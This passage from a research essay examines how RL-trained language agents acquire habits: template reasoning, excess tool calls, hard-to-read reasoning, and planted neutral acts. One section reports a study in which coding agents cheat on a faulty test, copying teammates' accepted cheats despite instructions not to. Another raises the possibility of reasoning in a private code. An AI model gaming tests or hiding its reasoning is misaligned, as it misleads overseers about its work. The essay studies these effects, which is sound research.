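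Reasoning can also become formulaic while its wording stays varied. An agent might write "I should plan carefully before moving a box" in a dozen different ways, all of which would fit any Sokoban puzzle. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. To detect it, they calculate the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning after each prompt in a batch. If the reasoning depends on the puzzle, it should be most probable after the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, reasoning that fit every puzzle equally well would be matched to the right prompt only by chance, 1.6% of the time.

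In the experiments, which mostly used a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters, this measure fell well before success rates did, while the variety of the reasoning stayed high. Across training runs, one version of the measure had a correlation of 0.39 with success, while the correlations between variety and success were slightly negative.

*RAGEN-2* traces the collapse to tasks on which all attempts score about the same. On those tasks the reward gives little guidance, but a penalty for departing from the original model and a bonus for variety still affect the update. When the researchers dropped such tasks from each update, average peak success with GRPO rose from 67.5% to 71.2%, which supports the link with weak rewards. The role of the penalty and bonus is less certain, because changing their strength altered the variety of the reasoning more than its dependence on the prompt.

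Template reasoning could be incidental or a useful general reminder. Researchers could test this by giving the agent reasoning it wrote for a different puzzle and seeing whether its next move changes. If the agent plays as well with that reasoning as with its own, but worse with none, the text helps only in a general way. *GTR* found a related problem in agents that work from images, where training that rewarded only outcomes failed to encourage reasoning in card games and household tasks.

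### Extra tool calls and needless checks

In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) counted how many times per question models called a search engine or ran Python code. They compared models that had only been told how to use the tools with models trained either by GRPO or by their own method, which penalises unnecessary calls. They scored mathematics by accuracy and factual questions by word overlap with the correct answer.

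| Model and questions | Calls: prompted, GRPO, penalty | Score: prompted, GRPO, penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, mathematics | 0.62, 1.13, 0.97 | 37.0, 51.7, 55.0 |
| 3 billion parameters, factual | 1.49, 2.54, 2.01 | 13.0, 36.3, 42.9 |
| 7 billion parameters, mathematics | 0.70, 0.96, 0.99 | 45.5, 60.2, 63.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, factual | 2.54, 2.87, 2.08 | 11.2, 46.8, 51.6 |

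Many of the extra searches were probably useful, since scores on factual questions roughly tripled or quadrupled. School word problems give better evidence of a useless habit. The larger model solved 90.2% of them without any tools. With tools, it made 1.08 calls per problem both before and after GRPO, and it solved 90.8% after training. The model already had this habit before GRPO, which taught it to get the right answer while using the tool.

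The lack of variation in the attempts helps to explain why. In the GRPO runs, few attempts avoided tools altogether, so training could rarely compare an answer with tools to one without. Chen and colleagues disabled the tools in at least 2 of every 16 attempts. They also reduced the reward for a correct answer by the factor

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(c - c_{\min})}$$

where $d$ is the share of attempts that failed, $c$ is the number of calls, $c_{\min}$ is the smallest number in any correct attempt, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a quarter of the attempts fail and $\beta = 0.5$, two unnecessary calls cut the reward to 0.53. On a question that nearly every attempt fails, the reward hardly changes, so the agent can still experiment with tools.

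The better scores don't prove that the extra calls were harmful, because the method also changed the weights of individual tokens. The researchers also trained their model to imitate 10,000 examples of tool use before reinforcement learning. If the GRPO models were also trained this way first, some of the increase in calls came from imitation.

The direction of the change also varies, so outcome-only training evidently has no general tendency to make agents do too much. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on small training runs, reports that a search agent called its tools excessively when no reward covered its behaviour. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), by contrast, search agents trained with GRPO made fewer calls as training went on and ended up citing fewer pages. Each call added to the risk of exceeding the length limit. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026)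 likewise describes agents that stop too early and guess.

Needless checking is harder to count, because a check can be worthwhile even when it finds nothing. In one of Fan and colleagues' runs with step credit, looking around and examining things fell from 23% of the agent's steps to 0.1% within 17 rounds. The second model had given these steps low scores, so this doesn't show what outcomes alone would do. Step rewards can also encourage checking. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Meng, 2026) objects that many of them reward steps that look like verification without estimating whether the step contributed to success.

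For a coding agent, it would be useful to compare, before and after training, the share of test runs that repeat an earlier run with no change to the code in between. The total number of test runs would be a misleading measure, since an agent that edits more code has more reason to run tests. Cursor's team noticed new habits in its coding agent, but that doesn't show whether the habits affect the result.

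### Hard-to-read reasoning

Some reasoning models write passages that people can barely follow, with odd words, broken grammar or a mixture of languages, and then give a clear answer. In 2025 Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found such passages in most of them, though not in the Claude models. When a model had to answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%.

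When Jose sampled several answers to the same question, the less readable ones were no more likely to be right. The poor style may therefore be a useless habit, even though deleting the less readable passages does damage, because deletion also removes any useful work they contain. Jose also found that reasoning was less readable on harder questions, where a model probably depends more on its reasoning, so deletion would do the most damage there.

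An outcome reward neither directly favours nor penalises obscure writing, so a model's style could drift. Obscure writing could also help performance a little. When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language and reported a slight loss of performance. Mixing languages may have been useful, or the extra reward may only have competed with the main one.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by editing the passages in different ways and letting the model continue:

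| What the passage does | Deleted | Rewritten in plain language | Replaced with filler of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No change | No change | No change |
| Useful work in an incidental style | Accuracy falls | No change | Accuracy falls |
| Useful work in a private code | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Gives the model more computation before it answers | Accuracy falls | No change if the length stays the same | No change |

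Jose's deletion test covers the first column of results. The rewriting test matters most because it changes the style but keeps the content. It needs a control, since any edit gives the model text it wouldn't have written. Researchers could rewrite readable passages in the same way and subtract any resulting loss of accuracy.

Even a clear result would apply only to the finished model, which may depend on its obscure notes because it trained with them, as the coding agent came to depend on its plan file. To find out whether the task itself requires obscure notes, developers would have to train a second copy with a reward for readability and compare the two.

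### A habit that needs no training

An agent can also pick up a habit from text it reads. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed them not to cheat and to report a task they couldn't complete. In the main experiments, with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could read a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

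The act became more common after it succeeded, as it would under reinforcement, but the agents' weights never changed, and the agents who copied the cheat had not been rewarded for it. When Vaid presented the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. If the effect worked like rewarding a pigeon with food, the agent's own success should have mattered more than a teammate's.

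Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives the agents permission and that even a rejected one shows them a method that passes the test. Permission appears to encourage cheating by itself. Among single agents who saw no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among team agents who had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

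The effect also faded quickly. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. What the model learned earlier also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

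A pigeon can also change its behaviour quickly, for example when a familiar light comes on, but only after repeated pairings have taught it what the light means. A language model can respond to a sentence it has never seen before. It therefore learns in two ways that are more neatly separated than they are in a pigeon. Training changes the model's weights over many attempts, and those changes last after the task ends. The model can also change its behaviour after reading one line of text, but this effect disappears once that line is gone from the context.

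Circling is harder to attribute to training because each repeated action becomes part of the agent's prompt and may make another repetition more likely. An experimenter could test this by editing the earlier repetitions out of the prompt and measuring the probability of the next one. If that probability drops sharply, the agent is copying its own recent behaviour, and training may have done little to create the loop.

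### Planting harmless acts

Most of these studies started with a habit and looked for its cause afterwards. A better experiment would plant the habits. Researchers would build a task that they could make 10, 50 or 200 steps long without changing the decisions that matter. They would offer the agent several optional acts that have no effect on the result, such as writing a label to a file that nothing reads. They would vary whether an act resembles a useful one, whether it comes early or late in the attempt, and how common it is before the main training.

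The acts must be neutral, so they shouldn't use up the step limit, and skipping one should produce as much text as performing it. Each act should also be available only once per attempt. If the agent had 200 chances to perform it instead of 10, and training summed the random pushes from all of them, the tendency would drift about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times as far for that reason alone.

The researchers would train several copies on outcomes alone, with different random seeds, and record how often each act occurs. They would also save some fixed points in attempts and measure each act's probability there before and after training. The possible causes predict different patterns:

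| Cause | Expected change in the planted acts |
|---|---|
| Drift | Up in some copies and down in others, with no change on average |
| Leak from useful acts | Up in nearly every copy, most for acts that resemble useful ones |
| Closeness to the reward | Up in nearly every copy, most for late acts |
| Clipping | Common acts tend to rise, and rare ones don't |
| Common cause with success | More frequent overall, but no more probable at the saved points |

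In the earlier illustration of drift, an act that began at 50% typically moved by 0.625 in log-odds. With drift of that size, detecting an average shift of 0.5 at two standard errors would take seven copies, because $2 \times 0.625/\sqrt{7} \approx 0.47$. Detecting a shift of 0.2 would take about 40 copies, which is practical only with small models.

Nobody appears to have published the full experiment. Yang and colleagues planted misleading cues rather than useless acts. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe came closer in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a small model from scratch to reduce strings of letters to a single target letter using fixed rules, so they could check every step. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so an attempt could be rewarded even if it contained an invalid step.

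With GRPO, invalid shortcuts stayed rare while valid ones became common. Another method, which trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts, produced many more invalid shortcuts. The researchers attribute the difference to failed attempts. Only GRPO uses these, and they weaken any shortcut that is more common in failures than in successes. Like GRPO, imitation shouldn't strengthen a neutral act on average, but its updates are noisier without failures for comparison, so chance can change the act's frequency more.

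However, the invalid shortcuts could change the final letter, so they were not neutral. The same environment could test neutral acts if the researchers allowed a step that replaces a letter with itself. They would have to exempt that step from the 256-token limit, or it would use up tokens the model needs for the solution.
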